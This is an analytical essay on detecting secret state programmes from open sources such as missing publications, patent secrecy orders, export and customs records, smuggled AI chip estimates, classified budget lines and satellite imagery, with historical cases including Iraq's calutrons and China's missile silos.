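In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart traces the gap to Leo Szilard, who in early 1939 began urging physicists outside the dictatorships to withhold their work on chain reactions. In a chain reaction, neutrons from one splitting nucleus split others, so a bomb or a reactor is possible only if each split releases enough neutrons. When Szilard first raised secrecy with Enrico Fermi, Fermi answered "Nuts!", but he later agreed to delay publication. Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals wait to print them.

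Several British and American physicists promised to cooperate, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact and thought important results were already leaking in America. On 22 April 1939 they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split. The paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

American physicists finally began withholding sensitive fission papers in the summer of 1940. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors, asking them to send fission papers to his committee before printing them. The committee let harmless papers through and withheld the rest, and within a few weeks it controlled all American publication on fission. The government took no part. When Szilard had asked it for help that April, an admiral had only suggested that the scientists might censor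 themselves.

So the gap that Flyorov noticed began about two years before the US Army took charge of the bomb project. Drawing Flyorov's conclusion in the autumn of 1940 would have been premature, because the lack of papers then showed only that American physicists thought fission was dangerous. By 1942 a large secret project did exist, but the journals looked much the same. Missing papers can show that people have begun to treat a subject as sensitive, but they are a poor guide to how far the work has progressed.

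The silence still protected useful facts. In 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and Fermi reluctantly kept the figure secret. German scientists measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on it and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

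### Looking for people who fall silent together

Flyorov relied on his own knowledge of the field. An observer with a database of publications can be more systematic, starting with a list of everyone who published regularly in the field before the suspected programme began, along with their employers and co-authors. A list of American fission specialists made in 1939 would have included Fermi, Szilard, Anderson and Walter Zinn. It would have missed anyone recruited straight from university, which is a serious weakness if a programme relies on new graduates.

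The observer then measures how much each person normally publishes, because a blank year means little for someone who writes few papers. If papers appear at random, a scientist who averages one a year has a 37 per cent chance of publishing none in a given year, compared with 5 per cent for a scientist who averages three. The best approach is to concentrate on the most productive people or to wait for two blank years, though waiting adds to the disclosure lag.

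The next step is to look for people who stop publishing at about the same time, especially if they have worked together or have complementary skills. Some will have moved to another employer or field, which may show up in the affiliation on a later paper or in new work with a former co-author. Common names can cause both false leads and missed cases. For example, a namesake's papers can hide the fact that someone has stopped publishing. A specialist who publishes under a false name will look like two people, one who has stopped publishing and another with no earlier record.

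Topics need tracking as well as people. Breit's committee approved some papers, so a physicist could have kept publishing after the most interesting part of their work had disappeared from print.

Finally, the observer checks whether public output has also fallen in similar fields, as it usually does in wartime. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, finds that patent filings in the United States had fallen by nearly half by 1943, as the war drew resources away from invention. Someone who looked at only one technology could easily have mistaken this general decline for a sign of a secret project.

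### When 45 people go quiet

Suppose a field has 400 specialists, each with a 5 per cent chance of going quiet in a given year for ordinary reasons, such as retirement, illness or promotion to a management job. On average 20 will do so. If they go quiet independently of one another, the standard deviation, which measures how much the number typically varies from year to year, is:

√(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.4

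In a normal year, therefore, about 20 people go quiet, give or take 4. If 45 do, that is 5.7 standard deviations above the average, and chance alone would produce such a year about once in two million years.

Smaller excesses are harder to interpret, particularly if the observer searches many fields with none in mind. If the threshold is set at two standard deviations above average (29 people in this example), about 2.3 per cent of fields will exceed it by chance. Screening 200 fields will then produce about five false alarms. If two of the 200 contain secret programmes and both are detected, the observer will have flagged about seven fields, most of them wrongly.

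A higher threshold would remove most of the false alarms but would also miss small programmes. Even the two-standard-deviation test would miss roughly four in ten programmes that recruited ten of the 400 specialists, because recruitment on that scale would raise the expected number of silences only to about 30.

Chance could not plausibly explain why 45 specialists stopped publishing, but groups of researchers often stop for innocent reasons. A new company that hired 25 of them and told them not to publish would account for the whole excess over the expected number. A funding agency might also have closed a grant programme, or a large laboratory might have switched to another subject.

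If one of these explanations is right, there should be other evidence for it. A company usually appears in a public register and eventually tries to sell something. After a funding cut, many of the missing people should reappear in neighbouring fields, and students should disappear along with their professors. If people with complementary skills vanish from several institutions and none of this evidence turns up, a secret programme becomes more plausible, though it could belong to a company rather than a state.

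Suppose a hidden programme would produce such a cluster 60 per cent of the time, while innocent causes produce a cluster in 5 per cent of fields. The likelihood ratio is 12. If the observer initially gave this field a 2 per cent chance of containing a hidden programme, the cluster raises it to about 20 per cent. That would justify looking at company registers, buildings and purchases, but not announcing a discovery.

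### Job notices, conferences and academies

Recruitment notices can reveal a programme earlier than missing papers can, because employers advertise jobs before the people they hire stop publishing. The most informative notices list an unusual combination of skills or are vague about the employer. But an employer may advertise jobs it never fills, and recruiters for the most sensitive posts can approach people privately. A later section examines China's recruitment of lithography specialists, which left some evidence of both kinds.

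Conference programmes list speakers, organisers and their employers, often months before any paper appears. If someone who spoke every year stops attending but continues to publish, the cause may be a travel ban or childcare. If they stop doing both, that is a stronger sign of secret work. Conference programmes also help to tell apart people with the same name, because they often give an employer and sometimes a photograph.

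National academies of science publish lists of their members, which can still include a scientist who has stopped appearing in journals. If an academy elects someone who has published almost nothing for ten years, its members may know of work that outsiders have not seen, though they may also be rewarding an administrator. The employer on such a list can be badly out of date, as Wang Ganchang's was in Bartke's directory.

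### Patent secrecy orders

Patents combine names with technical detail. An American applicant must describe an invention well enough for a person with ordinary skill in the field to make and use it. Keller (2026), in *Every Patent Is a Spy Report*, calls patent filings the world's largest open-source intelligence database, but governments can remove the most sensitive inventions from it.

In the United States, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep patent applications secret in peacetime. Patent office staff screen new applications and send any that look sensitive to the military or another agency. If the agency's head decides that disclosure would harm national security, the patent commissioner must issue a secrecy order, according to the Federal Register (2025). While the order is in force, the office will neither publish the application nor grant a patent. Each order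 lasts a year in peacetime, but officials can keep renewing it.

The list of subjects that can trigger a review is classified (Nestor 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*). The latest version released in readable form dates from 1971. It includes solar photovoltaic generators and inflatable boats as well as chemical warfare agents, so a missing patent does not necessarily indicate a weapon.

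*Invention Secrecy Activity*, Aftergood's collection of patent office figures, lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. The office imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before and 45 in 2020. The patent attorney Steve Hansen gives a more recent total of 6,543 in *Your patent sucks* (2026). The Navy requested 168 of the 356 new orders and the Air Force 113. The figures don't include the inventions' subjects, so an outsider can't tell whether the military had more to hide in 2024 or had become more cautious. None of the new orders was of the "John Doe" type, which the office imposes on private individuals and companies without government backing.

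Gross studied the Second World War, when the patent office used the same power on a much larger scale. It issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, covering roughly one in every 25 patent applications. At the height of the war it sealed more than half of the applications in the most affected fields, including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Officials lifted nearly all the orders at once on 30 November 1945, so secrecy could have lasted from a few months for an invention from 1945 to five years for one from 1940.

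Gross used this difference to estimate how secrecy affected later invention. For applications filed in 1940 and 1941, a secrecy order added about two and a half years to the wait for a patent. Gross then counted how often later patents cited the secret ones, allowing for differences between technologies and filing years. Among firms without contracts for war research, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940. The effect did not appear among contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with one another, or in the full sample.

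The gap was clearest in patents filed three or four years after the secret ones, and later faded. Gross infers that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-up inventions but did not make people permanently forget the originals. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, also find a large drop in follow-up inventions under the 1951 Act, which continued after officials lifted the orders. Citations measure how closely inventions are related, so neither result measures the total innovation lost.

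Gross's most discouraging finding for outsiders is that the secrecy orders seem to have worked. He took words that first appeared in the titles of secret wartime patents and searched for them in other patents and in millions of scanned books. Their use jumped only in 1945, when officials began lifting the orders in large numbers. Outsiders can't search for an invention by a name they have never heard, though they can list a field's leading physicists in advance and notice when those physicists stop publishing.

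A shortage of patents may also outlast the secrecy that caused it. Firms that received many secrecy orders during the war were less likely to patent in the same fields afterwards, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. An observer in 1955 might have mistaken the shortage for evidence of a current secret programme, when some of the firms had moved to other fields.

### A shrinking public record

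Foreign observers of China have lost some of the material this method needs. In April 2023 China National Knowledge Infrastructure, the country's main academic database, began cutting off many foreign subscribers' access to dissertations and conference proceedings. Dissertations are particularly useful because they link students to supervisors and laboratories. Losing a source also makes everyone who published mainly in it seem to stop publishing at once. To avoid this error, an observer has to recalculate each person's normal output using only the sources that have stayed open throughout.

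Conference lists have become harder to interpret too. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information. If a government discourages a whole field from travelling, a researcher's absence from an American conference is very weak evidence that they have joined a secret project.

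Names can also disappear from official websites. An archived copy of a deleted staff page still shows the person's speciality and employer, and comparing copies can show roughly when the page was removed. But institutions also remove people who have retired, changed jobs or come under investigation, so a deletion is most useful as evidence when the person has also stopped publishing.

Commercial secrecy is making it more common for AI researchers to go quiet, which makes a state programme harder to detect. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers and could hold back strategically important work on generative AI for six months. If the yearly chance of going quiet rises from 5 to 15 per cent, about 60 people in a field of 400 specialists will go quiet in an ordinary year, with a standard deviation of about 7. The 25 extra people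 who go quiet would then put the total 3.5 standard deviations above average, instead of 5.7. If the observer knows only that the normal rate is between 10 and 20 per cent, the expected number could be anything from 40 to 80, and 25 missing people would no longer stand out.

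## Evidence from money, equipment and supplies

A secret programme can hide its scientists' names, but it still has to buy equipment, often from foreign companies that keep their own records. An outsider can work out which purchases to look for by listing every known way of achieving the technical goal, identifying what each one requires, and excluding items with too many ordinary uses to be informative. This works best when a country can't make the essential parts itself. Uranium enrichment suits this method because it has generally required more foreign help than extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, according to ExportControls.info's *Preventing Illegal Exports*.

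A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. It needs a thin, strong rotor made of a material such as carbon fibre or maraging steel, a specialised alloy. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors found plenty of both materials in Iraq. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, by two of the inspectors, Davis and Kay, also describes an electron-beam welder with a special feature for holding rotor tubes. Many factories own electron-beam welders, so buying one is weak evidence of a centrifuge programme, but few buyers without centrifuges would want that feature.

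The quantities a state buys can indicate the scale of its plans. Iraq had enough aluminium tube for 2,500 centrifuge housings and enough iron cores for 10,000 centrifuge motors, although its declared goal was a plant with 1,000 machines. Either the real plan was bigger or Iraq was stocking up while it could. But the purchases were a poor guide to progress. Albright (1997), in *Iraq’s Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, judged that Iraq was still a few years from a working centrifuge plant when the war began.

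### The method that nobody was watching for

Working backwards fails if the list of methods is incomplete. Iraq's largest enrichment effort used electromagnetic separation, which the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge had used during the Second World War. A machine called a calutron sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply than the path of uranium-238, so the two land in different collectors. The United States declassified much of the technology after the war.

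In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that it believed would make plutonium for weapons. Later that year, Iraqi scientists compared methods of enriching uranium and ranked the electromagnetic method first. According to Albright, they saw it as an advantage that the open literature described the method well and that its main equipment was not on international export control lists. They also knew that it was expensive, needed many workers and wasted uranium.

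Davis and Kay found that any research laboratory could freely buy all the materials, machine tools, vacuum parts and electronics the method required. The magnets were the most conspicuous item, with iron pole pieces 4.5 metres across. Iraq's state electricity company ordered the pole pieces from Europe as rough castings, and Iraqi factories machined them into their final shape. The foundry's drawing showed a crude lump of iron, with little to indicate its purpose.

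Gaps in the control lists are only part of the explanation, since Iraq also obtained controlled centrifuge equipment from many Western suppliers. Intelligence agencies and independent experts had dismissed calutrons as obsolete and had not considered how much modern computer controls could improve them. Some experts still found it hard to believe that Iraq had chosen calutrons, even after inspectors began to uncover the programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected Tuwaitha, the research site where Iraq developed the calutrons, but its job was to check the nuclear material that Iraq had declared.

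Davis and Kay leave open whether the sheer number of ordinary parts should have aroused suspicion. It might have if someone had been counting, but there was little reason to count vacuum pumps for a method that no one expected a country to use.

One outside physicist, however, Gsponer (2001), recalls in *Iraq's calutrons* that he concluded in 1979 that Iraq had chosen this method. Iraq did not formally choose it until late 1981, though related work had started in the 1970s. Gsponer wrote his report on the discovery only in 1995, four years after the programme became public, so his account is weak evidence that outsiders could have predicted it.

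### How inspectors found the calutrons

Particles found on foreign hostages whom Iraq released in December 1990 were an early hint of calutrons, but American officials did not think the evidence conclusive, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

During the war, the Americans suspected that a large site at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, made centrifuges or missiles. A plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the site's biggest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. Bombers later destroyed Tarmiya and an identical site at Ash Sharqat. The attackers had correctly judged that Tarmiya was important without knowing what it was for.

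The first UN inspection team visited in May 1991 and ruled out centrifuges and missiles. During the visit, an Iraqi defector said he had been an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project, which explained Tarmiya's enormous power supply. Meanwhile, large metal discs kept appearing near Tarmiya and Tuwaitha as Iraqi crews buried them, dug them up and moved them.

On 23 June inspectors tried to see this equipment at a military base, but guards kept them out. When they got in three days later, the base was empty. On 28 June they arrived without warning at a compound near Fallujah that analysts had picked out from satellite photographs, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). Guards again refused them entry but let a few climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove around the compound, photographed the convoy and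 kept the film even though Iraqi security men shot at them. Iraq admitted to its enrichment programmes soon afterwards. The iron that had looked harmless at a European foundry was easy to recognise once Iraq had machined it into magnets.

Estimates of Iraq's progress then jumped. In July the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that knowledgeable people thought that without the war Iraq would have tested a bomb by the end of the year. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Albright later studied the programme's monthly reports, which inspectors had seized in Baghdad. According to these reports, Tarmiya's best month was November 1990, when its eight working machines produced about 5 per cent of what their designers intended. Albright thought that, starting from natural uranium, the site could not have made its first 15 kilograms of weapon-grade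 uranium before mid-1993, and probably not until a year or two after that.

A misunderstood word contributed to the error. Iraqi scientists said their test machines at Tuwaitha had an "availability" of 35 per cent, meaning the share of each run spent collecting uranium, however little the machines collected. Inspectors thought it meant the share of time the machines spent at full output. Albright calculated that in 1990 the machines ran at their design level only about 15 per cent of the time.

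In August 1990 Iraq secretly began a crash programme to build a bomb using the highly enriched fuel from its research reactors, a quicker route that outsiders learned about only in 1995. Albright thinks this might have produced a crude device by late 1991. The early forecasts may therefore have been close to the right date, though not because of the calutrons.

### Licences, customs records, companies and tenders

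Each kind of commercial record documents a different stage of a purchase. An export licence shows that a government allowed a sale. In March 1991 the US Commerce Department published a list of its licences for sensitive exports to Iraq since 1985, with the equipment, date, value, buyer and claimed use of each. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* analyses the list, which covers more than $1.5 billion of goods. According to a press report that the Wisconsin Project reproduces, only about $500 million of these goods reached Iraq, because some contracts fell through and sanctions stopped others. Counting licences as deliveries would therefore have overestimated the trade threefold. It would also have missed ordinary items that needed no licence, such as many of the calutron parts.

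Customs records are better evidence of delivery because they show that goods crossed a border, but they don't show where the goods went next. An investigator can check by comparing imports with what the buyer has installed. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 could be in storage, in transit or in China.

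A company register may list a firm's directors and address, which can link two buyers that seem unrelated. Shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, can hide the real customer, but a firm with a small office and huge orders stands out. American prosecutors say that one buyer of servers full of AI chips, called "Company-1" in their indictment, had nowhere to store or use most of what it bought. Such a firm could be a broker, though, so investigators also need evidence of where the goods went.

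Public tenders, which invite suppliers to bid for a contract, can reveal a purchase before it happens, often with technical specifications and a delivery date. They are most useful for finding the ordinary parts of a secret project, such as its buildings and cooling, since officials are unlikely to advertise for parts that would reveal its purpose. A buyer can cancel a tender, so a signed contract or a delivery is stronger evidence of a purchase.

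### Two ways to count smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have met some of the demand. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), which includes the Megaspeed and Company-1 cases, the research group Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in computing capacity equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. This median estimate is about a third of China's total AI computing capacity, and the 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

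Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. One was based on diversion, the point at which chips leave the legal supply chain. Epoch AI added up the cases alleged in indictments and news investigations, reduced the total to allow for claims that may be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000.

The other route is to estimate resale inside China, where selling the chips is legal and sellers need to attract customers. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, assuming between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and between 204 and 12,000 chips each. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, which gives roughly 120,000 chips. Epoch AI assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to about 145,000 for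 that year. The full calculation is more complicated because a few very large sellers can push the total up. It gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for both years together.

The two figures are useful together because they depend on different guesses. If investigators had noticed only 5 per cent of diverted chips, the diversion figure would be in the millions, which would require far more sellers, or much bigger ones, than reporters found. If the reporters had greatly exaggerated the market, the resale figure should be much higher than the diversion figure, but it is only about a third higher.

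The agreement is still fairly weak evidence. The top of each route's 90 per cent range is about nine or ten times the bottom, so the medians could be close by luck. The routes also share some news reports, so one bad report could distort both. They probably include some of the same chips too, but Epoch AI averages the two results instead of adding them, so it doesn't count any chips twice.

Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion estimate, but the combined median is nearer to the resale figure. Both estimates include a small chance of very large totals, and averaging random draws from two such lopsided distributions raises the median. Averaging also narrows the range, which is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely independent.

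Earlier estimates provide less confirmation than they seem to. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips in 2024, and an analyst at ChinaTalk later put the cumulative total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. But the ChinaTalk figure builds on the think tank's, and Epoch AI based much of its resale model on the same work.

None of these estimates shows who uses the chips. One $120 million order in Epoch AI's data was for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The total smuggled capacity limits how much of it a secret state programme could have, and a later section compares that total with the world's supply of chips.

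### The detection rate

The detection rate is the share of hidden activity that observers actually discover. The cases Epoch AI lists come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If observers discover a quarter of all smuggling, the simplest estimate of the total is:

282,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 1.13 million

This is about twice Epoch AI's diversion median of 530,000, mainly because Epoch AI does not assume that every alleged chip reached China. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the 282,000. In the larger, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, though it suggests that most of the rest went there too. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the servers did. The other case is Megaspeed's missing chips, about 111,000 H100-equivalents,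 of which Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all reached China. It then cuts the total by about another fifth in case the reports are inaccurate.

Taking the middle of each assumption, and leaving the remaining 30,000 H100-equivalents alone until the final cut, gives:

(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

Dividing 153,000 by 0.25 gives about 610,000, which removes most of the gap. The rest probably arises because the simulation runs thousands of times, drawing each input at random from a range, and the median of the results need not match a calculation that uses only midpoints.

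The choice of detection rate matters more than any of these discounts.

| Detection rate | Total if every allegation is right | Total after discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 260,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The last column covers nearly all of Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for the diversion route (180,000 to 1.6 million), so most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI based its 25 per cent estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It argues that the rate should be higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat smuggler can expose years of earlier shipments. This is reasonable, but chip smugglers may be better or worse at hiding than tax evaders.

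Epoch AI also gives two 90 per cent ranges for the rate, 10 to 80 per cent in its main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. The median is about 25 per cent in both, so the central estimate hardly changes. The difference affects the low end, where the discounted total is 190,000 at 80 per cent and 260,000 at 60 per cent. Readers can't tell from the published range which version Epoch AI used, because the other uncertain inputs widen it too.

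A single detection rate also gives poor estimates when a few large cases dominate. Without Supermicro and Megaspeed, the known cases would come to 30,000 H100-equivalents, and dividing by a 25 per cent detection rate would give an estimate of 120,000. An analyst who made that calculation before either case came out would have missed most of the trade, even if the rate was right for small smugglers.

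### Secret lines in American defence budgets

An outsider can also look at what a government spends without explaining it. The Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, lists its research projects and their costs in *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). Some groups of named projects end with an item numbered 999, "Classified Programs", which has a cost but no description. The Army's classified items show what stage the work has reached. For the 2027 fiscal year, it requested $33 million for secret applied research and $261 million for secret prototypes and components. The Air Force gives less detail, with $29.1 billion in a single line under operational systems.

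A sudden rise in these budget lines is not enough to identify a new secret programme, and it may not even mean that secret work is taking a larger share of research money. The total for classified research rises by 58 per cent, from $37.2 billion in 2026 to $58.7 billion in the 2027 request. The whole research budget rises by 63 per cent, so the secret share falls slightly, from about 18 to 17 per cent. If we count only money from the annual spending bills, however, the secret share rises from 22 to 27 per cent.

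The totals may also be incomplete. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) finds that "classified programs" made up $89.9 billion, or 10.6 per cent, of the Pentagon's 2025 budget request, but warns that the budget may include other secret programmes without that label.

One organisation's budget sometimes includes money that another will spend. The Air Force budget has long included "pass-through" funds for other agencies. In the 2027 request these come to $52.3 billion, or 13.4 per cent of the Department of the Air Force's budget, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending*. Anyone who assumes that all the department's secret money is for aircraft and satellites could be badly wrong.

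The public sees even less of intelligence agencies' budgets. On 21 April 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published a single figure for the 2027 national intelligence request, $81.9 billion. The 2026 request was the same, according to another Congressional Research Service primer. The separate total for military intelligence rose from $33.6 billion to $50 billion in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*, again without details. An unchanged total can hide a large new project if officials cut something else, and a rising total doesn't show what the extra money will buy.

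### The $9 billion for AI chips

On 22 May 2026, a month after ODNI published its figure, the *New York Times* reported a leak about a request that was not apparent from the totals. Current and former officials told the newspaper that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for advanced AI chips for the intelligence agencies. They said a shortage was preventing the CIA, the NSA and others from using the newest models on classified networks. The White House declined to discuss the shortage and complained about "selectively sourced, unverified claims", but did not specifically deny the request. The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted the report as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), and OpenAI cites the original in a letter urging the government to secure more computing capacity.

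According to the original report, Congress still had to approve the $9 billion. The administration was moving a further $800 million from other uses to buy computing capacity sooner. An AI-generated summary on an OECD website, *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns*, leaves out the need for congressional approval, so a reader could easily think the agencies already had the money.

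The sum is large even for American intelligence, at about 11 per cent of the national request. The report does not specify which budget the money belongs to, so the sum can't be matched to any published total. At the prices in the Supermicro case, $9 billion would buy servers equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. The real number would be lower, because some of the money is for the infrastructure around the chips. Even if Congress approved the money at once, the agencies would have to wait for Amazon and other suppliers to build data centres that are physically separate from those serving ordinary customers and have liquid cooling and very large power supplies.

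## Evidence from sites, power use and physical traces

Large data centres need cooling equipment and power supplies that are hard to hide from above. Reactors, missile silos and most other heavy construction are also hard to hide. Outsiders can use satellite images to check on a site without supplier records or willing sources. The images show how big a site is, but seldom what it is for or who uses it.

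### What optical, radar and infrared images show

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, so their images look like photographs. Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are coarse, but they show cleared land and new buildings. At a resolution of 50 centimetres, an analyst can pick out the main parts of a data centre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires a resolution of about 30 centimetres. Korda (2026), in *Eyes in the Sky*, recalls that in 2010 the best images most researchers could afford had a resolution of about a metre. Several companies now sell images at 25 centimetres or better.

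Unlike optical cameras, radar satellites can image the ground through cloud and at night. They send out their own pulses and combine the echoes recorded at many points along their path into one sharp image. If a satellite later repeats its path, software can compare the two sets of echoes and mark where the ground has changed, even by amounts too small to see. This can reveal that heavy vehicles have been using a road that looks the same in two ordinary photographs.

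Thermal infrared sensors measure heat, which helps show whether a finished site is running. Allison and Herzog (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that new thermal satellites can detect the heat of a reactor or an enrichment plant. But many ordinary factories are warm too. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal drone images to tell whether a data centre is operating, but it could not do this at a Chinese military base.

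### From a candidate site to a confirmed one

Few outsiders can afford to search a whole country in fine detail. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. China covers roughly 9.6 million square kilometres, so one pass at the lowest price would cost about $144 million. Analysts usually start with a hint from the news or a coarse free image, and buy sharp images only of promising places. For example, Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, and looked for freshly cleared land there. They recognised the data centres because the buildings matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

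Analysts can then use older images to date the construction, which took place between the last image without the building and the first image with it. Epoch AI finds that low-resolution images are available about every three days, weather permitting, but high-resolution ones are sporadic and can be months apart. Images also can't show workers installing chips. For American sites, Epoch AI assumes that this and the other indoor work take 150 days after the roof is finished, and allows more time if the cooling or power equipment is not yet in place.

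Analysts then work out a building's function from its layout. Besides cooling units, a data centre usually has rows of backup generators and a substation. A building of the same size with nothing but lorries around it is probably a warehouse. An analyst who has studied only one country can misread sites in another. For example, American substations are usually outdoors, while Chinese ones are often indoors.

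The last step is to find confirmation independent of the images, such as a building permit or a local government notice. Official documents need checking too. The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images with announcements about two data centres, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Tennessee, and found that the stated progress did not always match what was on the ground.

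### The air samples of 1949

Some traces travel far from the site that produced them, as radioactive dust from the 1949 Soviet nuclear test did. Northrup and Rock, writing in the CIA's classified journal, report that the alert came from a filter paper carried for three hours on an aircraft at 18,000 feet between Japan and Alaska. It gave 85 counts per minute, above the alarm threshold of 50, which had been lowered from 100 on 1 August. A second paper from the same flight gave 153, which would have triggered the alarm even at the old threshold.

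One radioactive filter could have had a natural cause, as every earlier alert had. Over the holiday weekend, staff in Washington plotted how quickly the radioactivity faded, and the curve increasingly resembled that of fresh fission products. By 16 September, 92 special flights had brought back more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts per minute, though the crews did not know why they were collecting them. According to Burr, the Navy also found debris in rainwater it had been secretly collecting in Alaska and Washington since April.

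Chemists could date the debris from the ratios between its fission products, which decay at different rates. If two products start in equal amounts, with half-lives of 10 and 40 days, a quarter of the first and 71 per cent of the second remain after 20 days, so the ratio of the first to the second has fallen from 1 to 0.35. Meteorologists separately traced the winds backwards and estimated that the explosion, which took place on 29 August, had happened between the 27th and the 29th.

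By the time Truman spoke, American scientists knew that fresh fission products were drifting across the Pacific. They had only inferred, though on strong evidence, that the products came from a Soviet plutonium bomb. A panel under Vannevar Bush considered several other explanations and judged most of them technically unlikely. Truman announced only "an atomic explosion". The isotopes in plutonium from the Alaskan rainwater later pointed to an explosion rather than a reactor accident. The site was also uncertain at first, because analysts had found no sound wave in their records. When they looked again, knowing roughly when the explosion had happened, they found weak signals at two stations, which helped them place the site within 100 miles.

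Internal secrecy and cost-cutting hampered the detection effort. Physics Today (1996) describes the Navy laboratory's exchanges with the Air Force office as mostly one-way because of excessive compartmentalisation. In mid-September, while the planes were still collecting debris, a defence research board ordered an end to spending on the system, and the Air Force had to persuade the board's chairman to reverse the order.

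### Missile silos in the Chinese desert

Analysts found the Chinese silo fields by recognising the domes that hid their construction. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists used a short video on Chinese state television to locate a missile training area near Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia. Inflatable domes, like those over winter tennis courts, stood on its silo construction sites. According to Korda, the domes protected the work from the desert weather and hid it from satellites. But parts of the silos lay in the open beside some of them, so analysts learned that such domes indicated silo construction.

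Decker Eveleth, a student who had worked on China's missile forces, then found about 120 similar shelters near Yumen, in Gansu province. *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) explains that the search depended on near-daily images with a resolution of only 3 metres. The site covers about 700 square miles and a high-resolution image only about 30, so searching with sharper images would have required at least 24 of them and a reason to buy them. Lewis and Eveleth first said that construction had begun after February 2021. Older images showed that it had started in March 2020, though most of the work came later. The public learned of the field on 30 June 2021, about 15 months after work began.

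Korda found a second field near Hami, which his organisation announced on 26 July. On 12 August a US Air Force research institute publicised a third, near Ordos. The published totals included both counted and extrapolated silos. At Hami, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field*, domes covered 14 silos and workers had cleared ground for another 19. The estimate of 110 came from extending the grid across the site, so more than two-thirds of those silos did not yet exist.

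China did not announce what it was building, and some people suggested that the silos were wind turbines (Kristensen and Korda, 2021). James Lewis, an image analyst at the defence company L3Harris, compared a year of radar images and found new roads and a large wind farm near the silos, according to SpaceNews (2021). He concluded that the turbines were there to power the silos, but the images can't show where the electricity goes.

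Analysts disagreed more seriously about how many silos would hold missiles. In the late 1970s the United States planned to move 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that an attacker would have to destroy every shelter. Jeffrey Lewis, Eveleth's co-author, leaned strongly towards the view that Yumen was built for a similar scheme, while Eveleth was neutral. Kristensen and Korda thought this was possible but asked why such a scheme would need more than one silo field.

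Estimates of China's warheads depend heavily on how many of its new silos hold missiles. The Federation of American Scientists calculated that China's intercontinental missiles then carried about 185 warheads. Filling the silos at Yumen and Hami would raise this to 415 with one warhead per missile, or to more than 875 with three. The same photographs were consistent with all these totals, since China could also have left most of the silos empty. According to the Federation, the Pentagon judged in its 2025 report that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the 320 silos in its three fields. Most of the silos may therefore be empty, and China could still be moving missiles among them to hide which ones are loaded.

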